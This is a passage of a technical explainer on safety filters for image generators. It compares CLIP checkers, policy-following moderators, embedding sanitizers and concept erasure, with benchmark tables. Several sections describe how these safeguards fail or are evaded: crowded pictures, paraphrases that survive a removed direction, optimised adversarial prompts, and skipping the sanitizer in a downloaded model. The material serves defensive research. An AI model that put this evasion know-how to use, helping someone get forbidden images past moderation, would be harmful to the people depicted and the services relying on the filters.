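In this illustration, the filter misses any object with a share below about 0.24. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 only reduces that limit to about 0.17, and the filter then flags more harmless pictures that slightly resemble the concept.

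In real CLIP vectors, an object's share doesn't have to match the area it covers, and the rest of a picture is usually related to it. Rain and wet pavements, for example, also suggest umbrellas. The assumed threshold of 0.3 isn't comparable with the safety checker's either. But Rando and colleagues found the same weakness in the real checker, which missed forbidden content more often when a picture contained a lot else. This can happen without an adversary, because many people like detailed pictures.

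### Scoring regions separately

Rando and colleagues suggested, but did not test, dividing the picture into parts and checking each one as a fix. Suppose a filter cuts the picture into nine tiles and the umbrella mostly fills one of them. The umbrella's share might be 0.2 in the whole picture but 0.8 in that tile, which raises the similarity from 0.24 to 0.97.

The filter now has nine chances to make a mistake. If each tile had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a harmless picture would be

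$$1-0.99^9\approx 8.6\%$$

Tiles from the same picture are not independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The developer would still need a stricter threshold for each tile and would lose some recall. The encoder also has to run nine times, or more if the tiles overlap to avoid splitting objects.

Small tiles also remove context. A curved handle alone could belong to an umbrella or a walking stick, and two parts that are harmless separately may break a rule together, so a filter would have to check the whole picture as well. Rando and colleagues also suggested retraining the encoder so that explicit content has more influence on the vector, but this helps only with the kinds of content included in the retraining.

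### Comparing with an acceptable concept

A fixed threshold treats a similarity of 0.18 the same way in every picture. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, replaced it with a comparison. Their filter measures the picture's similarity to an unacceptable concept, s_u, and to an acceptable one, s_a, and converts the difference into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(s_u-s_a)}}$$

The check rejects the picture if p is above 0.5, which means the picture is closer to the unacceptable concept than to the acceptable one. For a ban on umbrellas, the acceptable concept might be "fashion accessory". If a picture has a similarity of 0.12 to "umbrella" and 0.10 to "fashion accessory", p is 0.88 and the check rejects it. A fixed similarity threshold of 0.19 would have let it through.

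Comparing a picture with both an unacceptable and an acceptable concept helps when the picture is crowded, because content unrelated to either concept lowers both similarities by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. This advantage can disappear if the background resembles the acceptable concept. For example, Espresso compares "violence" with "peaceful", so it might well classify a small fight in a wide, quiet landscape as peaceful.

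The acceptable concept also determines what the filter blocks. For nudity, Das and colleagues chose "clean" over "clothed" because "clothed" made the filter block pictures with only a little bare skin. For a specific character or person, they used the broader category, such as "robot" for R2D2. They then fine-tuned CLIP on about ten prompts for each concept, with one picture per prompt, to push the two concepts further apart.

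The team compared Espresso with an earlier filter, a small neural network trained on 776 labelled pictures to classify CLIP's picture vectors. The first two columns of numbers give the share of unacceptable pictures that each filter missed with ordinary prompts. The next two give the highest share each missed across five kinds of adversarial prompts, and the last gives the share of harmless pictures that Espresso blocked.

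| Concept | Earlier filter | Espresso | Earlier filter, adversarial | Espresso, adversarial | Harmless blocked by Espresso |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 95% | 40% | 1% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 91% | 38% | 8% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 100% | 70% | 1% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 100% | 37% | 6% |

Espresso missed less in every row, but it still let through more than half of the disturbing pictures. Das and colleagues blame the category for being vague and covering many unrelated subjects. The earlier filter blocked about 1% of harmless pictures for each concept. A service that ran all four Espresso checks would block between 8% and 16% of harmless pictures, depending on how much the checks' mistakes overlapped. The harmless pictures came from 200 everyday captions, so the test gives little information about swimwear, medical drawings or war photography.

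The miss rates may be overstated. The pictures counted as unacceptable came from the I2P prompts, which mostly gave harmless pictures when Zhang and colleagues tried them. If some of the test pictures were harmless, Espresso was right to pass them, but they were counted as misses.

Ambiguous names caused a different problem. With "Nemo" as the unacceptable concept, Espresso's score for preserving harmless pictures was 0.37 on a scale where 1 means no loss. Das and colleagues suspected CLIP was mixing up the cartoon fish with the ship's captain. When they changed the concept to "Nemo fish", the score rose to 0.97, though on a different set of test pictures. A developer has to notice this kind of mistake before fixing it, though the fix itself takes only a minute.

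The team also calculated how far somebody could alter a picture's vector without changing the verdict. If g is the probability that the picture is unacceptable and Γ the threshold for refusal, a picture that the filter refuses stays refused as long as the change δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|\le\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\tau+2\,|g-\Gamma|}\right)\|v\|$$

With τ = 100 (the scaling factor in the earlier formula) and Γ = 0.5, even a picture with g = 1 has a guaranteed margin of only about 1% of the vector's length. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which someone can edit the vector directly. A user who can only write prompts has much less control, so Espresso may hold up far better in practice, but the proof alone doesn't establish that.

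### Moderators that read a written policy

CLIP filters need a short phrase for each concept, but many rules contain exceptions. A rule such as "No open umbrellas indoors, except in theatre scenes" doesn't fit into one vector. A multimodal language model accepts both pictures and text, so it can check the picture against the whole rule.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) divides this work into steps. The developer first rewrites subjective rules into criteria an observer can check. The system then skips rules irrelevant to the picture and splits each remaining rule into preconditions. For the umbrella rule, these would be whether there is an umbrella, whether it is open, whether the scene is indoors and whether it is a theatre scene. The model answers each question quickly from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, corrected for bias. It reasons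 at length only about doubtful cases.

Changing such a rule has an effect only if the model follows the text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 pictures, almost all of which were allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. A nude in an anatomy lesson, for instance, might be acceptable on a medical site but not in a family app. The 2,000 test cases covered 28 policies on subjects from nudity to brand logos. Besides overall accuracy, the study measured how often a moderator got both verdicts right when it judged the same picture under two policies.

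| Moderator | Correct verdicts | Both verdicts right | Seconds per picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 |
| People | 89.0% | – | – |

Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model from Google, scored far below that because they usually gave the same verdict under both policies. They mostly applied the definition of an unsafe picture they had learned in training, so a service that edited the policy text for one of these models would see little change in what it blocked.

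Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on the same family of policies that half of the test used. On the other half, which used unfamiliar policies, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% on that half, although PolicyShiftGuard still got both verdicts right more often. The labels are also imperfect. Three AI models described each picture, a majority vote settled disagreements, and fixed rules turned the descriptions into labels. People who judged the pictures independently disagreed with about one label in nine.

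Most models did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, brands, regulated goods or text inside the picture, where a small detail can decide the case. Reasoning at length made some untrained models more accurate but slower. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 raised its score for getting both verdicts right from 18.6% to 29.8%, while its time per picture rose from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard did worse when trained with written reasoning than when trained on short answers. *SafeVision* (2025) claims a time below 0.1 seconds per picture for another moderator that follows policies supplied by the user.

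*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, compared moderators that saw only the picture. It reports the F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of blocked pictures that really are forbidden:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The team's own 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.91 across six image collections, compared with 0.86 for its best rival and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. These averages conceal some severe failures. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 on pornography but 0.0025 on weapons, which it almost never recognised. No moderator exceeded 0.88 on hateful memes, where a harmless photograph and a harmless caption can combine into an insult.

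These scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. GuardReasoner-VL, a public moderator, scored 0.84 in the SingGuard comparison on *UnsafeBench* (2024), a set of about 10,000 human-labelled pictures. Song and colleagues measured 0.39 and 0.48 for two versions of it on the same benchmark. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49 in one comparison and 0.07 in the other. The two teams may have used different instructions or policies, and each had a competing model of its own. Neither ranking is a reliable guide to choosing a moderator, so a developer should test the candidates on the service's own policy and pictures.

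The pictures need to come from the service's image model too. *UnsafeBench* found that AI-generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex than real ones, and that the two kinds form separate groups when a model turns them into vectors. A moderator trained on photographs may therefore do worse on generated pictures, even when a person sees the same object in both.

### Harm that the pixels do not show

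A more accurate image filter doesn't help when the rule depends on something outside the picture. A realistic portrait of a woman in a swimsuit could show an invented person, a model who has licensed her likeness, or the user's neighbour, who knows nothing about it. The picture could be identical in all three cases, and a filter that checks only pixels must then treat them the same way.

Suppose a service produces 200 pictures that look alike in every relevant way, but 60 of them show someone who did not consent to being depicted. A filter that passes them all misses 60 forbidden pictures, and one that refuses them all blocks 140 allowed ones. Changing the threshold can't separate the two groups because their scores are the same.

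A filter can recognise some identities. Das and colleagues tested Espresso on four celebrities, comparing each name with "man" or "woman", and it let through very few images that a second CLIP model could identify as the celebrity. But CLIP learned these faces from captioned pictures on the internet. It was probably not trained on any captioned pictures of someone's neighbour, and a service can't keep a list of every private person. Recognising a face also doesn't show whether the person consented, since a celebrity may be making the picture for her own advertisement.

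A picture's purpose is just as hard to see. The policies in Song and colleagues' benchmark allow exceptions for medical education or news, which moderators have to judge from visible signs. A generated picture can show a lecture hall without having any educational use. The benchmark's privacy category has similar limits because it covers visible information such as number plates, which a moderator can find without learning whether the driver agreed to the picture.

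A hosted service can give the moderator more information than the picture alone. If the user uploaded a photograph, the service can compare faces to check whether the generated picture shows someone from it. The moderator may also learn from the conversation that the person is a classmate or that the user wants to pass the picture off as real. However, users can lie, and a checker that runs only on the finished file has none of this information.

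The developer can also base the rule on facts the system can observe. A rule against sexual pictures made "without consent" requires knowledge the service rarely has, whereas a rule against any sexual edit of an uploaded photograph of a person can be applied by checking only the upload and the result. This broader rule will block some adults who want such pictures of themselves, but it protects people who haven't consented without requiring the filter to determine consent. For children, a rule based on apparent age avoids a similar problem, since an invented person has no actual age to verify.

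## Removing a concept from the text embedding

Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses when given the prompt "a man without glasses". Li and colleagues tried to remove them by editing the text embedding. The glasses still appeared when they zeroed only the vector for "glasses", or only the EOT embeddings after the prompt. Zeroing both removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture too.

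Zeroing both reduced a detector's average confidence that a picture contained glasses from 0.819 to 0.084 over 1,000 pictures. These averages are not the proportion of men who wore glasses.

A safeguard that edits the embedding therefore has to remove a concept from every position that carries it, while leaving the rest of the prompt intact.

### How a word reaches the other positions

Each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so in "a man without glasses" the vectors for "a", "man" and "without" contain no information about glasses. The 72 EOT positions all come after "glasses", so each can encode its meaning.

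Concepts are harder to remove from longer prompts. Li and colleagues added 8, 16 or 32 descriptive words after "glasses" and again zeroed both the word's vector and the EOT embeddings. The detection scores were 0.39, 0.46 and 0.43, several times higher than for the short prompt. Because the added words came after "glasses", their vectors could carry its meaning too. Zeroing still worked on some long prompts, mainly those in which most words named objects in the picture. In an example from *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) removed a concept's own word from an embedding, but Stable Diffusion could still draw the concept from what the other vectors had absorbed.

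The EOT embeddings of a prompt are also nearly identical. When Li and colleagues overwrote all the word vectors with a single EOT embedding, the pictures still showed roughly what the prompt described. A CLIP-based score for the match between picture and prompt fell only from 0.82 to 0.77. In a separate test on 100 pictures, they kept only the strongest shared components of the EOT embeddings, and about eight on average were enough to reproduce the original picture almost exactly.

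Because of this duplication, a safeguard can remove a concept from most of the EOT embeddings and still fail. In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used prompts that implied nudity and switched off the image model's attention to the EOT positions, a few at a time. The model drew a clothed person when all of them were off, but still drew nudity when one or two were left on.

That demonstration used a pair of similar prompts, but the same team has broader evidence from its own safeguard, which edits the cross-attention weights and can target either the concept's keyword or the EOT embedding. Adversarial prompts succeeded in 53.1% of attempts when the safeguard targeted only the keyword and 9.8% when it targeted only the EOT embedding.

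### SuppressEOT

Li and colleagues' own method, SuppressEOT, edits the unwanted word and the EOT embeddings together. For "a man without glasses", it stacks the vector for "glasses" and the 72 EOT embeddings side by side in a matrix with 768 rows and 73 columns:

$$\chi=\big[\,c_{\text{glasses}},\;c_{\text{EOT},1},\;\dots,\;c_{\text{EOT},72}\,\big]$$

A singular value decomposition, χ = UΣVᵀ, then splits this matrix into components. Each component is a direction present in the columns to different degrees, and its singular value σ measures its overall size. All 73 columns contain information about glasses, so Li and colleagues expected the largest components to contain most of it. Their examples supported this, since the glasses disappeared when they set the two largest singular values to zero but stayed when they set only the 70 smallest to zero.

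SuppressEOT doesn't cut off a fixed number of components. It shrinks every singular value according to its size:

$$\hat\sigma=\sigma\,e^{-\sigma}$$

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.09, 1 becomes 0.37 and 10 becomes 0.0005, so the strongest components almost vanish while the weak ones hardly change. The software then rebuilds the matrix with the new values and puts its columns back into the embedding. The vectors for the start marker, "a", "man" and "without" stay the same.

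Simpler edits worked less well. Multiplying the whole matrix by 0.1 also changed details that should have stayed the same, such as a man's hat, because the EOT embeddings describe the entire prompt. Replacing the decomposition with the average of the EOT embeddings lowered the glasses score only from 0.81 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for SuppressEOT.

On 100 everyday captions with various objects to remove, however, shrinking the singular values only reduced the average detection score from 0.451 to 0.367. Most of the improvement came from a further step that runs during the first 20 denoising steps. The software compares the attention maps produced by the edited and the original embedding, then adjusts the edited one to make this quantity smaller:

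$$L=\|\hat A_{\text{keep}}-A_{\text{keep}}\|^2-0.5\,\|\hat A_{\text{drop}}-A_{\text{drop}}\|^2$$

A is an attention map from the original embedding, and Â is the corresponding map from the edited one. The first term keeps the wanted words' maps close to the originals, and the second pushes the unwanted word's map away from its original. With this step, the detection score fell to 0.132. Without the first term, it fell further, to 0.069, but the rest of the picture changed more, with structural similarity to the original at 0.407 instead of 0.552 (1 means identical).

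The adjustment takes about half a minute per picture, which is a long time for a hosted service. A bigger obstacle to using SuppressEOT as a safeguard is that the prompt has to name the unwanted content. Li and colleagues designed it for users who name what they want removed, such as glasses. Someone who wants a forbidden picture has a reason not to name what it shows, and without the name the software has no word vector to put in the matrix. If the prompt does contain the name, a blocklist can also find it, and SuppressEOT's only advantage is that the user gets a cleaned picture instead of a refusal.

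### Finding a concept that the prompt does not name

CE-SDWV, a system by Tu and colleagues, learns the concept in advance from many related words. A language model lists these words and writes sentences that contain them. For an umbrella ban, the list might include "parasol" and "brolly", with sentences such as "A wet brolly stood in the hall". The system encodes the sentences and collects the vectors of the listed words along with the EOT embeddings. For sexual content, Tu and colleagues collected 4,769 vectors. They then applied a singular value decomposition and kept the five strongest directions to represent the concept.

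If these directions are the columns of a matrix B, the system changes each vector c of a new prompt to approximately

$$c'=c-BB^{\top}c$$

This projection subtracts the part of c that lies along the five directions and leaves the rest. The system applies it to every vector in the prompt, so it doesn't have to work out which words are responsible. In practice, the system adds each vector to the stored matrix, repeats the decomposition and sets the five largest singular values to zero. Adding one vector turned the stored directions by only 0.0056 degrees on average, so the result should be almost the same as the formula's.

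The image model wasn't trained on embeddings with parts missing, so its pictures lose detail. CE-SDWV therefore adjusts the cleaned embedding late in the denoising to bring the denoiser's predictions closer to those for the original prompt. It first removes the part of each adjustment that lies along the concept's directions, which would otherwise restore some of the forbidden content. On the I2P prompts, a detector found 84 exposed body parts with this restriction and 134 without it.

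Embedding Sanitizer, which Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, developed, uses a trained network. For each vector c_i, one part of the network estimates a harmful component h_i, and another gives it a score s_i between 0 and 1. The system then subtracts the component in proportion to the score:

$$c_i'=c_i-\alpha\,s_i\,h_i$$

The developer chooses the strength α, and the team set it to 3. A harmless word should get a score near 0 and stay almost unchanged.

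To train the network, Qiu and colleagues generated pairs of random word sequences that were identical except that the first contained a target word, such as "violent", and the second contained its replacement, such as "peaceful". The network learned to turn the embedding of the first sequence into that of the second. The researchers used one word pair for each of seven categories of harmful content. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

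This training handles synonyms poorly. If a synonym such as "brutal" appears in a random sequence, it is in both versions, so the network learns to leave it unchanged. The team therefore ran the harmless version through the network too before comparing the two. With this change, the system removed 85% of nudity detections on one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 57% without it. When trained on natural sentences instead of random words, the system removed 48% on the same set.

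A word's score depends on its context. "Suit" scored 0.64 in an idiom for nakedness and 0.05 in "formal suit". A developer can use the scores to see which words led to an edit, something CE-SDWV's projection doesn't show directly.

SAFREE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training. According to Tu and colleagues, it detects tokens related to unsafe concepts in the embedding and adjusts them. They warn that the adjusted vectors may fit the image model poorly and so lower image quality. Measurements by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. With ordinary captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 30.97 to 26.79 under SAFREE, the lowest of any method they compared.

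### How well the methods held up

The next table compares results on sexual content with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without the safeguard.

| Method | Nudity on I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SuppressEOT | 57% fewer detections | Not tested |
| CE-SDWV | 89% fewer detections | 0.85% and 8.47% of attempts succeeded |
| Embedding Sanitizer | 90% fewer detections | 85% to 99% fewer detections |
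| SAFREE | 71% fewer pictures with nudity | 22% to 50% of attempts succeeded |

Tu and colleagues measured SuppressEOT as well as their own system. Many I2P prompts don't name any sexual content, so the researchers had to choose the token closest to the concept and have SuppressEOT remove that. SuppressEOT left 316 of 743 detections, nearly four times as many as CE-SDWV. The SAFREE figures come from Chen and colleagues, who also tested their own method in that comparison. Without a safeguard, between 58% and 84% of the adversarial attempts in their test succeeded.

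The figures for Embedding Sanitizer are based on counts of exposed body parts, and one picture can contain several. In the set where it removed 85% of detections, 1,000 adversarial prompts had originally produced 1,738 detections, and about 258 remained. Almost 26% of the prompts still succeeded if each remaining detection was in a different picture, but the attack success rate was much lower if the detections were concentrated in a few pictures.

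When Chen and colleagues tested SAFREE on the same 1,000 prompts, 44.6% of them succeeded. Embedding Sanitizer's worst result was a lower success rate than that, even though Qiu and colleagues set their nudity detector to a more sensitive threshold. Other differences in settings may have affected the results, but Embedding Sanitizer probably held up better on these prompts.

It removed 90% of sexual content from the I2P pictures, but only 68% of hateful content and 67% of illegal activity. The average over the seven categories was 75%. A word pair such as "illegal" and "legal" gives the network little information about what an illegal activity looks like.

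Qiu and colleagues also compared Embedding Sanitizer with negative prompts, a built-in feature of Stable Diffusion. Given a negative prompt, Stable Diffusion replaces the empty prompt's embedding in classifier-free guidance with the embedding of the unwanted concept. This pushes the image away from that concept, even if the user's prompt doesn't mention it. Negative prompts removed 57% of the harmful content on I2P but only 31% on the three adversarial sets, where Embedding Sanitizer averaged 92%.

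All three adversarial sets were fixed collections, so the test didn't include a user who changes a prompt after seeing what Embedding Sanitizer does to it. CE-SDWV's 8.47% figure comes from prompts that Tu and colleagues optimised for the test. It is unclear from their description whether the optimisation took the suppression step into account. If it didn't, someone who can repeatedly test prompts against the complete system may succeed more often. The 0.85% figure comes from a collection made without access to the image model.

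Tu and colleagues also tested removing 20 harmless kinds of object. CE-SDWV kept the chosen object out of the picture in 91% of cases, while other objects remained recognisable in 99%. SuppressEOT kept the chosen object out in only 23% of cases, even though every prompt named it. This is surprising because SuppressEOT had reduced the detection score for cars from 0.664 to 0.042 in a test by Li and colleagues. Tu and colleagues used a different, fine-tuned version of the image model for the object test, which may explain part of the difference.

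The 91% is also weak evidence about paraphrases. Every test prompt had the form "an image of" an object in some artistic style, and Tu and colleagues had learned each object's directions from sentences with the same wording.

### Why a paraphrase can survive

A projection can remove a concept's name but miss a paraphrase, as this invented example shows. Suppose a service bans umbrellas and its embeddings have only three numbers. The image model responds to umbrellas along the direction g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its response to a prompt's vector c is the dot product g · c, and it draws an umbrella if the response is above 0.4.

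The defender doesn't know g. They encode the word "umbrella", get (1, 0, 0), and remove that direction from every prompt's embedding, which sets the first number to zero. The paraphrase in the table could be "a dome of waterproof cloth on thin metal ribs".

| Prompt | Vector | Response | Vector after removal | Response after removal |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| "Umbrella" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.00 |
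| Paraphrase | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 | (0, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.42 |

The word "umbrella" no longer has any effect, so a defender who tests only that word will conclude that the safeguard works perfectly. The paraphrase loses more than half of its response but stays above the threshold, so the model still draws the umbrella.

The removed direction was close to the right one, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to g. If b is the removed direction and all vectors have length 1, the largest response that can survive the removal is

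$$\sqrt{1-(g\cdot b)^2}$$

For a similarity of 0.8 this is 0.6, well above the threshold. The defender would need a similarity of about 0.92 to bring every possible prompt down to 0.4. Few real prompts come near the worst case, but an attacker searches for the ones that do.

This is another form of the filter–generator gap. The defender learns the direction from the text encoder, but the denoiser determines which directions produce an umbrella. If the defender knew g and removed it, the response to both prompts would be zero. In the real model, no single direction determines the response as g does, because each cross-attention layer applies its own matrices to the embedding and the image doesn't depend on the embedding so simply. The defender can allow for this by removing several directions, as CE-SDWV does.

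### The effect on permitted prompts

In the example, the defender can stop the paraphrase by also removing (0, 1, 0), which changes the paraphrase's vector to (0, 0, 0.1) and lowers its umbrella response from 0.42 to 0. But other prompts may depend on that direction. Suppose "a small tent in a meadow" has the vector (0, 0.6, 0.4). Its umbrella response is 0.36, so the model doesn't draw an umbrella and the prompt is harmless. The model responds to tents along h = (0, 0.8, 0.6), also with a threshold of 0.4.

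| Directions removed | Umbrella response to the paraphrase | Tent response to the tent prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Only g | 0.00 | 0.55 |

After the second removal, the tent disappears from a picture that never contained an umbrella. Tents and umbrellas are both domes of cloth, so their directions overlap. Removing only g would have kept the tent, though with a weaker response. The user sees a meadow without a tent instead of a refusal, and may not realise that a safeguard removed it. A count of refused prompts wouldn't include this mistake either.

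Tu and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the number of directions that CE-SDWV removed. The table gives nudity detections on the I2P prompts and two quality measures for pictures generated from 30,000 ordinary captions. FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones, and lower is better. Higher CLIP scores are better.

| Directions removed | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
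|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (original model) | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| 1 | 314 | 13.52 | 30.88 |
| 3 | 243 | 13.56 | 30.87 |
| 5 | 84 | 13.66 | 30.80 |
| 7 | 78 | 13.78 | 30.51 |
| 9 | 62 | 14.21 | 30.43 |

Increasing the number of directions from three to five reduced detections by 159 with almost no loss in quality. Increasing it further to nine reduced detections by only 22 more and worsened both quality measures. Tu and colleagues also noticed distorted faces with seven and nine directions, and chose five.

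The average losses are small, and with up to seven directions FID is slightly better than for the original model. But as with the tent, the losses are probably largest for permitted prompts close to the forbidden concept, such as those for swimwear, classical statues or medical drawings. These losses would barely affect the average, because most of the captions describe everyday scenes that have little in common with nudity.

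Increasing the vocabulary from 50 to 4,000 vectors reduced the remaining nudity detections only slightly, from 93 to 87, but improved the FID from 15.89 to 13.82. The extra vectors mainly helped the system avoid damaging other content.

Embedding Sanitizer has a similar trade-off, which depends on how much weight its training gives to leaving ordinary captions unchanged. When Qiu and colleagues dropped this goal from the training, the system removed 96% of detections on the set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, but its CLIP score on ordinary captions was only 27.1. Their chosen setting removed 85% and scored 31.0. Giving ordinary captions ten times as much weight raised the score only to 31.25 and reduced the share of detections removed to 48%.

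A developer can also change the strength α after deployment. Qiu and colleagues suggest a higher value for users who repeatedly break the rules, to limit the damage to other users' pictures. But the same α applies to all seven categories, so a service that raises it because a user keeps asking for gore will also edit that user's swimwear prompts more heavily.

### Moving to other models

Embedding Sanitizer needs access only to the text encoder during training, so a developer can use one trained copy with several image models that share an encoder. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 with similar results. Newer models often have more than one encoder. Tu and colleagues applied CE-SDWV to SDXL, which has two, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three, but they published sample pictures without success rates.

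Anyone who has downloaded the model can skip a step that runs between the text encoder and the denoiser. Qiu and colleagues therefore also retrained the text encoder to produce the cleaned embeddings itself, but this lowered the average removal rate on the three adversarial sets from 92% to 81%.

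## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Concept erasure builds the safeguard into the weights, which anyone running the model needs. ESD and UCE, both from 2023, are two examples, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both for comparison.

### Training the model away from a name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the concept's name, not pictures of it. The developer makes two copies of the denoiser, keeps the original weights θ* in one, and further trains the other, whose weights are θ.

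For a ban on umbrellas, the copy in training first draws part of a picture from the prompt "umbrella". The frozen copy then makes two predictions for the unfinished latent, one with that prompt and one with an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance uses the difference between two such predictions to push a picture towards the prompt. ESD uses it to set a training target on the opposite side. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the objective as a squared error, which in the notation used for the denoiser is

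$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\Phi_\theta(z_t,c)-\Big[\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\big(\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]\Big\|^2$$

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for "umbrella". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. If the trained model reaches this target and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, guidance with α = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 for the original model. Guidance therefore amplifies the erasure, as it normally amplifies the prompt.

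The formula comes from the aim of making a picture x rarer the better the concept describes it:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw two street scenes, and "umbrella" describes them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. With η = 1, the scene with the more obvious umbrella becomes 8 times less likely than the other. With η = 3, it becomes 512 times less likely.

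The effect also depends on which weights the developer trains. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. In their study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that a picture came from a particular artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12.

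ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoiser, which can add a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The team used this variant to remove nudity. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u with η = 1 produced 134. Higher values of η removed more of it but also damaged pictures of ordinary objects.

| η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects |
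|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The team also made ten ESD-u models, each with a different kind of object erased. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. Its accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy on the other objects to 49.4%. Churches were hard to remove. The model sometimes dropped only the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures.

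During training, only the concept's name has a target. The objective averages over many latents and denoising steps, but always with the same c. It does not specify what the model should do with "parasol", a description of an umbrella, or "tent". The outputs for those prompts change only because they depend on the same weights, which can help erase a synonym but damage a related concept. *CRCE* (2025) identifies this failure to account for related and unrelated concepts as ESD's key limitation.

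### Solving for new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) proposed UCE, a method that requires no training. It edits only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn text vectors into keys and values. Each matrix multiplies a text vector directly, so the developer can calculate the best replacement in less than a minute.

The developer makes a list E of concepts to erase, with a substitute for each, and a list P of concepts to preserve. For an artist's name, the team used "art" as the substitute. For nudity, they used an empty prompt. If c_i is the vector of an erased concept and c_i* that of its substitute, the new matrix W minimises

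$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2$$

The first sum is small if the new matrix treats the erased concept as the old one treated its substitute. The second is small if the preserved concepts give the same results as before. The solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

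UCE therefore constrains the model's behaviour only at the listed vectors. The invented three-number embeddings from the projection example show the consequences. In that example, the image model's response to a prompt c was g · c, with g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the model drew an umbrella if the response exceeded 0.4. If the developer now edits g to make the response to "umbrella" 0 and leave the response to a tent unchanged, the smallest such edit gives g = (0, 0.6, 0).

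| Prompt | Vector | Original response | After erasing "umbrella" | After erasing the paraphrase too |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Umbrella" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrase | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Tent | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lamp | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.01 |

The edit meets both demands exactly, but the paraphrase still produces an umbrella. Its response is 0.42, the same as after the projection, because removing a direction from the weights has the same effect here as removing it from the embedding. If the developer adds the paraphrase to the list, the only weights that meet all three demands are about (0, −0.16, 1.15). With these weights, the paraphrase no longer produces an umbrella, but a prompt for a lamp, which was on neither list, does.

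The real matrices take vectors of 768 numbers, so a developer can erase far more concepts before the requirements conflict this badly. "Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" (UCE) erased different numbers of artists' styles while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000, then measured the quality of images generated from ordinary captions.

| Styles erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
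|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |

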